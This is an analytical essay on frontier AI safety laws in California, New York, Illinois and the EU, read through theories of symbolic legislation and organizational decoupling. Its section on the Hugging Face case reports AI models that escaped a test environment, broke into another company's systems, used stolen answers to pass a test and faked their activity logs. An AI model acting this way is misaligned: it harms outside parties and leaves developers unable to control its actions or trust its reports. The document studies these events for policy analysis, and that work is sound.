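# Symbolic Legislation and the Gap Between Formal Compliance and Practice in Frontier AI Law

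## What frontier AI laws require and where compliance can stop short

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. California enacted the first such state law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union covers the same companies under its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Many of these duties are to produce documents, such as a plan for handling catastrophic risk, a report when a model is released, and a notice to the government after a serious incident. A legal duty to publish or report information is a *transparency duty*, which differs from a duty to reach a set level of safety.

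Sociologists of law and of organizations have found that companies often meet a legal duty on paper without changing their working decisions, and that courts and regulators can come to accept the paperwork as compliance. There is also evidence that some disclosure rules, and some rules that companies wrote for themselves, did change conduct. Most of this research concerns older fields of regulation, and whether it applies to AI depends a good deal on what the new laws require.

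### The four regimes

California's law is known by its bill number, SB 53, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a single regulatory template, and long passages in them are identical.

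In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act sets general duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. The Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the relevant part here.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
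|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Same | AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories providing such models |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with detail | Publish and follow, with a yearly outside audit | Write and follow; full text to the EU's AI Office, public summary where necessary |
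| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in New York | Part of the report at release |
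| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel | No provision | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel | Listed as a sign of healthy risk culture |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

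The state laws define a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or started training, a model above the computing threshold. Computing used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all counts toward that threshold. Developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish basic facts about each release and report incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would break the law without facing those fines.

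The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it on the assumption that it would bind only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Signing the code is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign is still subject to the AI Act and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

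California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in effect.

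Section 22757.15 of California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. The companies subject to these fines by definition take in more than $500 million a year. Several web summaries incorrectly give the maximum as $10 million. New York's original RAISE Act did allow fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

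The European powers go further than fines. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the extreme case it can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and expects them to continue much as before. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

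### A plan of the company's own

All four regimes center on the *safety framework*, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The leading developers published such documents before any law required them. California's legislature noted this in its findings and cited the uneven quality of voluntary reporting as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

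SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, and the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the response to incidents, and the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

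SB 53 sets no safety limit that an inspector could measure, such as a cap on the concentration of lead in drinking water. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition determines which harms a company's plan must address, but the company decides how probable such a harm can be before it must hold a model back, and which tests and safeguards to use. The law gives the state no power to block a release.

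The legislature knew this when it wrote that it intended to create more transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Scholars of regulation call this design *management-based regulation*, which requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan instead of meeting a fixed standard. It is a reasonable choice where regulators know less than the companies and the technology moves quickly. It is also enforceable to a degree. Breaking a promise in the published framework violates state law. So does making a materially false statement about compliance, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a commitment. However, these rules give companies an incentive to draft vague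 promises, because a precise promise exposes them to a penalty that a vague one would avoid.

The other regimes each counter that incentive in part. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no comparable general power. In Illinois, the outside auditor will see unredacted documents, describe any material deviation from the statute's framework and reporting rules, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor still judges whether the company has substantially complied, which mostly means whether it has followed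 its own plan.

The EU Code comes closest to a rule about the decision itself. Under its Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own test for "acceptable", but for the main risks they have to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, add a safety margin, and justify to the AI Office why a model that passes is safe enough. One document can serve for both the Code and SB 53. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that marks which passages derive from each.

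### Reports, incidents and insiders

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card, the technical report that developers commonly issue with a model. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

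The EU's equivalent, the Model Report, is far more demanding, but it goes mostly to the AI Office rather than the public. It includes the results of relevant tests, random samples of the model's outputs, the reasoning behind the decision to proceed and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Each signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

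The riskiest uses of some models occur inside the company before public release, so the state laws also require companies to give the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market, although its wider duties to assess risk also cover development.

California requires frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state, a term that covers mainly actual harm and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public will learn little from the individual reports because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly report with anonymized,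 aggregated information about the incidents.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The term covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who just trains the model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois copied the ban and SB 53's anonymous reporting channel but left out the rule on proof.

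### From a published document to lower risk

For one of these laws to make anyone safer by the intended route, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The company publishes a document.
2. Its staff carry out the procedure in the document.
3. The result changes a *development decision*, meaning a choice about whether, when or how to train, secure, use internally or release a model.
4. The changed decision lowers the risk.

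In a hypothetical framework, a developer promises that its staff will test before each release whether the model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and that it will hold back any model that does until safeguards are in place.

Compliance can first stop short in the document a company is required to publish. The company may publish nothing, or only a sentence about assessing biological risks "as appropriate", without specifying a threshold or a consequence. A missing document is easy to notice, but a vague one is harder to challenge because a court would have to decide how much description the statute requires. If legislators wanted little more than a published document, the law is *symbolic legislation*, meaning that it serves to express a position or satisfy a public demand and is not equipped to change the conduct it addresses.

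Now suppose the commitment is clear, but the company moves the launch up by three weeks. The biology team tests an earlier version of the model and skips the slowest part of the exercise, and the release report describes the assessment as complete. This is *policy–practice decoupling*, in which an organization adopts a formal policy but does not carry it out. The company may still have a biosecurity committee with a charter and regular meetings. Such a committee is a *symbolic structure*, an office, policy or procedure that signals compliance whether or not it works. An outsider reading the report would see nothing wrong, so the failure would probably come to light only through an employee, an auditor or an investigation.

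Compliance can also fall short less visibly, even when a company completes every step. For example, compliance staff might turn the question "could this model help someone build a weapon?" into a launch checklist item that reads "biology report filed". Sociologists call this *managerialization*, the recasting of legal duties as management tasks, shaped by business aims. If regulators then start treating the filed report as what the law demands, the result is *legal endogeneity*, in which regulated organizations' own practices come to define what the law is taken to require.

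Suppose instead that the staff run every test and the model crosses the threshold. Executives conclude that the test overstates the danger, revise the threshold, publish a justification within 30 days and release on schedule. The company may well have formally complied with SB 53. This third link is the hardest to judge from outside, because a release on schedule would also have been the right decision if the model had tested safe, so it doesn't by itself show whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. Judging that requires a case where the result was bad, or good evidence of what the company would have done without the rule.

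Finally, the company delays the release for two months and adds a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions. This changes the release decision but may not reduce the risk. The test might have measured textbook knowledge when amateurs mainly lack laboratory skill. Users might get around the filter in a week, or thieves might copy the weights and run the model without it. Such a failure is called *means–ends decoupling*, in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Diligent staff and an honest auditor could miss it because everyone followed the framework.

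These failures need not be permanent. In *recoupling*, a formal policy that existed only on paper comes to govern daily work. For example, a test that began as a formality may be given a budget, a persistent team leader and eventually veto power. Publication can also bypass the second link. A company that knows rivals, journalists and the attorney general will read its risk summary may strengthen a safeguard before anyone runs the official test, so a weak procedure does not by itself show that the disclosure had no effect.

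## Laws that express concern without requiring change

A law can fail because companies don't properly comply with it, but also because the legislature passed it without the means to change anything. Voters who worry about a danger want to know that someone is dealing with it, but few will check whether anyone has. Businesses that would lose money under a strict law read every clause. Legislators can satisfy both groups by passing a law with a strong-sounding title and weak requirements.

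### Symbolic reassurance

In the early 1960s, the political scientist Murray Edelman developed a theory of laws that express concern without requiring change, set out most fully in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that people want resources from government, such as money, licenses or freedom to act, but also want signs that the government has threats under control. Small, organized groups pursue the resources and notice when they lose them. A large, unorganized public cannot easily tell whether a new agency has changed anything, so creating the agency may be enough to end public protest. Edelman called the resulting calm "quiescence".

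He thought this did more harm than a law that simply had no effect. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), he argued that when legal symbols reassure people about economic threats, organized groups can claim more resources than they otherwise could. One of his examples was the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. He wrote that the commission stressed the duty of public service most emphatically in decisions that let owners tighten their control of an area or transfer licenses at inflated prices.

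On this account, a weak AI law could be worse than none if it led people to stop asking for a stronger one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made nearly the same argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. He warned that the bill, which covered only the largest models, "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

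Edelman's theory is hard to test by watching politics alone, since the public may also go quiet because a law worked. Testing it also requires examining the conditions the law was supposed to change.

### The Norwegian housemaid law

In December 1948 Norway passed a temporary act on the working conditions of domestic servants. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and two colleagues, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri, studied whether the act had made any difference. Their 1952 book became a classic of Norwegian sociology of law. *Lovers virkning* ("The Effects of Laws"), an extract from a Norwegian thesis, describes the study's design and results.

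In 1950, about a year after the act took effect, the researchers interviewed 221 maids and 218 employers in Oslo. They turned the act's provisions into questions whose answers would reveal a breach. They asked the maids 165 questions and the employers 136, most of them open-ended.

In about half of the jobs, the working day exceeded the act's main limit of ten hours. A fifth of the maids had no fixed Sunday off, and a quarter of the jobs had no fixed time off on a weekday. Either side could demand a written contract, but only a small minority had one. The act also required overtime pay, but most maids had no regular arrangement for it.

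Eighteen percent of the people interviewed had never heard of the act, and a third of the maids and a quarter of the employers could not name a single provision. But the researchers found practically no connection between knowing the law and following it, so ignorance did not explain the breaches. Six years later Eckhoff led a similar study in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger, with roughly the same results, although people who knew the rules now followed them somewhat more. So the newness of the act does not explain much either.

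According to *Lovers virkning*, the act showed signs of a political bargain, which explains why enforcement was weak. It satisfied its supporters by appearing to protect maids and its opponents by lacking effective enforcement rules. In practice, a maid who wanted her ten-hour day would have had to demand it from the person in whose home she worked.

The study compared working conditions with what the act required, but did not measure what the act changed. If three quarters of maids had worked more than ten hours before 1948, a fall to one half would be real progress. The thesis also criticizes the researchers for going from the statute to the questionnaire without first working out how to measure the act's purpose. Still, breaches were so common that the act's promises were clearly unfulfilled.

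### Laws that demand too much

A law can also be symbolic because it requires the impossible. The legal scholar John Dwyer argued this in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation*, a 1990 article about American environmental law. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains that the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous air pollutants required quick and strict limits on any pollutant that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed as hazardous, but let the agency decide what to list. One could read the act as requiring the protection of health at any cost, so listing a widely used chemical might have forced whole plants to close.

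The agency therefore listed very little. In two decades it issued standards for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). In 1990 Congress abandoned this approach and ordered standards for more than 100 named pollutants. Dwyer argued that the agency listed so little because legislators had taken the credit for voting for a risk-free environment and left it to decide the unpopular question of how much risk to accept.

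Giovinazzo (2019), in *Defending Overstatement*, replies to Dwyer that impossible mandates can be useful, and his main evidence comes from a different part of the same act. The EPA must set air quality standards for common pollutants such as ozone on health grounds alone, without considering cost. Ozone has no clear safe level above zero, so literal obedience would mean stopping traffic and closing factories. The EPA instead sets a strict but achievable standard, and the agency and the states consider cost when they choose how to meet it. Industry asked the Supreme Court to let the EPA consider cost when setting the standards, and in 2001 the justices unanimously refused. Giovinazzo argues that Congress expected resistance and wrote an absolute duty so that the agency could not use cost or uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

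The two parts of the act had similarly lofty goals but very different results, most likely because they gave the agency discretion over different things. With hazardous pollutants, the agency could avoid the whole duty by not listing a chemical. With ozone, it had to review its standard every five years, but had discretion over how to carry the standard out. Discretion over whether a duty starts is much more dangerous to a law than discretion over the details, and SB 53's incident rules leave a good deal of discretion over whether duties start.

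### A test for symbolic law

In *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (2007), the German environmental policy scholar Jens Newig identifies such laws more systematically, by comparing how far a law achieves its stated purpose with how much it benefits the politicians who pass it. A law is symbolic if it does little about the problem but benefits those politicians, and they could have foreseen this. The test excludes statutes that openly declare a value and impose no duties, since they deceive nobody.

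Newig applied it to Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995. Ozone from traffic and industry fumes had alarmed the public, and in one poll 86% of Germans supported speed limits during summer smog. The car industry fought even temporary limits because it feared a precedent for the motorways. The act allowed driving bans only above a high ozone level, and even then it exempted many drivers. It did very little about ozone. But Newig counted newspaper articles on the subject and found that attention dropped abruptly after the act, whereas interest in environmental problems normally fades slowly. His contrasting case was a 1983 ordinance that cut sulfur dioxide from large power plants and other furnaces.

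The articles came from one left-leaning daily, though he reports the same pattern in the other national papers. He blames the politicians but also the many citizens who were willing to be deceived, perhaps because an effective law would have taken their own cars off the road.

A third German case, a 1994 waste law, achieved almost as little as the smog act, but Newig considers it less symbolic because its makers believed it would work. A disappointing result therefore isn't enough to show that a law is symbolic. The law may be badly drafted, in which case the gap should surprise the people who wrote it, and they should want to close it once they know.

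Compromise is harder to separate from symbolism because most laws involve some compromise. In an ordinary compromise, each side gets part of what it wanted, such as an eleven-hour limit when one side asked for ten hours and the other for twelve. The housemaid act was a different kind of compromise, in which one side got the wording it wanted and the other got the outcome. Because anyone can call a weak law a first step after it has failed, lawmakers who intend a law as a first step should say so at the time, and the law should either collect information they can use later or include a way to revise it.

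### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53's incident reporting is a fair subject for this test because the legislature wrote down what it was for. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), prompt reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let the government respond when dangerous capabilities appear. Under the act, a *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

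1. Someone gains unauthorized access to the weights of a frontier model, or modifies or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

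The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category until someone was hurt. The second category is even narrower because it covers only disasters on the scale of the act's catastrophic risks, which a government would probably learn of without a report. Only the fourth category can require a report before anyone is harmed, and it contains several conditions that a developer can dispute.

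Late amendments narrowed the theft and loss-of-control categories by requiring death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records that amendments also removed independent audits. The act's drafting is also slightly untidy. Its whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" separately to include theft of model weights that leads to property damage, and the act doesn't explain the difference.

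The report is easy to write. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California set a very high threshold for a very light duty. In Dwyer's account, the EPA had a reason to list few chemicals, because listing one had enormous consequences. Filing a short confidential report has no comparable consequences for a developer, so the usual argument for a narrow trigger is weak here.

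### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating internally had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The legislature's findings had described something close to this, an advanced capability that emerges without warning and harms an outsider. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an Office of Emergency Services official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

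The statute is less clear than that. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition element by element. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply and only the fourth could.

The models appear to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they could also be described as using every available means to do a task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, more than two weeks after the agency gave its view, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That finding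 makes the deception element easier to satisfy.

The exclusion for evaluations causes the most confusion. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, it was not testing whether the models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this element arguably met.

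They find the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and the event was far from causing mass injury. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage a little, so greater hacking skill alone can't be enough. A reasonable argument on the other side is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July event involved both. Informed people could disagree about whether the event "demonstrates" a higher risk of deaths or billion-dollar losses.

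The state attorney general has opened an investigation and may disagree with the emergency office. But a reporting rule that needs this much argument has already partly failed. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how much the risk has risen, without the details that a report would supply. A company deciding these questions alone has a strong incentive to resolve any doubt in its own favor.

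The agency's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Some reporting threshold is sensible, because AI companies deal with phishing emails and software bugs like everyone else, and an office that received a notice about each would soon stop reading them. But that doesn't justify where California set the threshold, since few people would call an AI model's unprompted attack on another company routine.

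Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier incident in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The state may have received other reports that are not public, and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027. Based on the public record, though, the incident rule has done almost nothing to serve its stated purpose.

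### Reassurance or a first step

SB 53 fares better on the political half of Newig's test. Newsom praised it for putting safeguards in place while keeping California ahead, but he also said that it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A politician trying to lull the public would not normally say that. The California Assembly's committee analysis was also open about the bill's "light-touch approach" and its lack of set standards.

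The law's defenders give a positive reason for starting small. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited in its findings. The guide calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last.

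One of them has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, both of which have a stake in the law. That does not make the argument wrong, and it is a good one for the parts of SB 53 that require companies to publish frameworks and test results, since those parts produce a steady supply of documents whether or not anything goes wrong.

The "trust but verify" approach works badly for incident reporting. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face case came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and investigators whom OpenAI allowed in on limited terms, and none of it came from a report under SB 53. Verification is also weak. ARI objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this objection, since the Office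 of Emergency Services can receive and review reports but has no stated power to inspect a company or demand its records. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The act requires large developers to send the state summaries of internal-use risk, but it does not say how thorough the underlying assessments must be, so the state may learn little from them. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward a company for assessing less, because a company that has not looked for risks has little to summarize.

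Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The annual review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, though the legislature can still amend it. New York and Illinois have copied that definition word for word, and Illinois enacted its version ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. New York may be able to address the problem more easily, since its new AI office can add reporting requirements without another vote.

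OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, asked California on August 21, 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would fit the Hugging Face case almost exactly, but it would not by itself cover the theft of a model's weights. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

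OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so its motives drew some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could form a "moat" around large developers because smaller ones would struggle with the cost, though he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). How much the duties would hurt smaller developers depends on whom the amendment would cover, and SB 53 already exempts them from its heaviest duties. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

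Now that everyone can see the gap in the incident rule, it is unclear whether the rule is still symbolic. In Edelman's theory, a symbolic law keeps people quiet, and in Newig's smog case, newspapers lost interest as soon as the act passed. In California, the gap led to a hearing and an argument over the statute's wording, and it led a company that the law regulates to ask for tougher rules. Without SB 53, there would have been no threshold for officials to explain and no definition for critics to dispute. The law prompted demands for its own repair instead of quieting people, which counts in favor of the first-step reading.

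However, people learned of the gap because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies chose to disclose it, not because of the reporting rule. If they had kept quiet, the state would have received no reports under the same rule, and that absence could have been mistaken for a sign of safety. KQED asked how many similar events other developers had decided not to mention, and SB 53 gives the state no reliable way to find out.

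For now, the incident rule looks more like a weak compromise than a deliberate deception, mainly because its makers were frank about how little the law did. Before July 2026, legislators could honestly believe that the fourth category would cover a model that escaped and attacked someone. That excuse will weaken, because any who leave the definition unchanged next year will know that the state's own emergency office reads it otherwise. Norway did not revise its housemaid act until 1963, although the act was officially temporary and Aubert and his colleagues had shown eleven years earlier how often employers broke it.

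## How written policies come apart from daily decisions

SB 53's rules on safety frameworks are stronger than its incident rule, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. But someone at the company still has to run the tests and act on the results, and organizations of every kind write policies that their staff ignore. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offered the explanation that most later research starts from.

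### Why an organization keeps a policy it does not follow

The two sociologists asked why organizations keep adding formal structure, such as departments, rules and procedures, if it does so little for the work. The standard theory held that organizations have this structure because it coordinates the work, but researchers who observed organizations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

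Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations gain legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival by adopting the offices and procedures that outsiders expect, whether or not these improve the work. People come to regard them as the proper way to pursue a goal and stop asking whether they work. A company that lacks a safety department looks negligent, so creating one makes it look more responsible even if the department does little. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts can be useful to managers even if nobody reads or believes them, because after a failure the managers can show that they decided prudently.

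Written policies often get in the way of daily work. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when an official curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. Some rules only add costs, such as a requirement that a bus company run a route with hardly any passengers. Different outsiders may also expect incompatible things. An AI developer's investors might expect a launch this month while its safety framework calls for two more months of testing.

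Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organization can respond when the structure expected of it doesn't fit its work, and found a problem with each. It can refuse to adopt the structure, but then it loses support. It can follow every rule rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but then it can't manage its dealings with them. It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, but this destroys the legitimacy it wanted. Or it can promise reform, but this concedes that its present structure is no good.

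So organizations tend instead to keep the formal structure and let daily work depart from it, which is the original idea of decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. They define goals by activity instead of result, so a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than to cure them. They collect little data on whether the work succeeds, and inspection becomes a ritual.

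The arrangement depends on managers trusting that staff are doing their jobs, and on outsiders trusting that the organization does what its documents describe. Meyer and Rowan thought outsiders often went along with this willingly, because an accrediting agency or a board of trustees finds it easier to accept a credential than to investigate what lies behind it. Inspection may uncover a gap between policy and practice, and even proposing it implies that somebody isn't acting in good faith. The theory therefore predicts that decoupled organizations will try to minimize inspection. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) write in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of this research, that such organizations must avoid close scrutiny or face exposure as frauds.

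Scholars differ on how deliberate this decoupling is. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan's original theory as describing a "conscious disconnect" between structure and practice. Meyer and Rowan were more charitable, writing that the confidence and good faith involved were "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit to a facade often also commit to making things turn out well behind it. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

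Departing from a written policy is easier to defend in a school than in an AI company. A teacher who ignores an unsuitable curriculum sees the pupils every day and can adjust. A team that skips part of a test of whether a model could help make biological weapons gets no such feedback, so it has little information on which to base its own judgment.

### When the theory predicts a gap

Meyer and Rowan thought that how closely an organization follows its policies depends on how easily outsiders can evaluate its work. At one end of the range are producers such as car manufacturers, whose output anyone can evaluate, so customers and inspectors make them follow their policies. At the other end are organizations such as high schools, whose methods are uncertain and whose results are hard to appraise. These survive by having the right structures.

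Some of a frontier AI developer's results are easy to check, and others are hard. Its customers can find out in an afternoon whether a coding model writes working code, but nobody can observe an attack that a safeguard prevented. A model that has caused no disaster might be safe, or it might not have reached a dangerous user yet. On this theory, one should expect the same company to manage capabilities tightly and catastrophic risk loosely.

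How easily outsiders can check an organization's work can change over time. Meyer and Rowan noted that American schools had once given specific training against strict standards and later moved to vaguer services judged by certificates. AI developers could move in the other direction. If researchers developed a dangerous-capability test that everyone trusted, outsiders could check a developer's safety work much as buyers check a car.

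Their paper made an argument with examples but did not measure how often decoupling happens. For two decades, most of the evidence came from case studies. The first large counts came from research on the pay of American chief executives.

### Pay plans that paid nothing

In the 1980s, large investors complained that executives were not accountable enough to shareholders. A popular remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which pays the chief executive in shares or cash only if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. Executives generally prefer less risky pay. A company could please both sides by announcing a plan and never making a grant under it.

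Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 large companies over two decades and found that many adopted such plans but did not use them. This was especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had been performing badly. Later adopters were less likely than early ones to use their plans and tended to adopt them for appearances.

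Westphal and Zajac next studied what a company gained from an unused plan. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they tracked 408 companies, which adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. The companies made no grants under 102 of those plans, or 52%. Slow implementation doesn't explain this result, because the researchers looked for grants until the end of their data and found that every company that used its plan had done so immediately.

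Investors rewarded plans that companies never used about as well as plans they did use. In the two days around the announcement, share prices rose 2.1% more than market movements would predict for companies with unused plans, and 1.9% more for companies with used ones. The gain was still there more than a year later. How a company explained its plan mattered more than whether it used it. Among companies with unused plans, the two-day gain was 2.8% for those that described the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, and 1.4% for those that did not.

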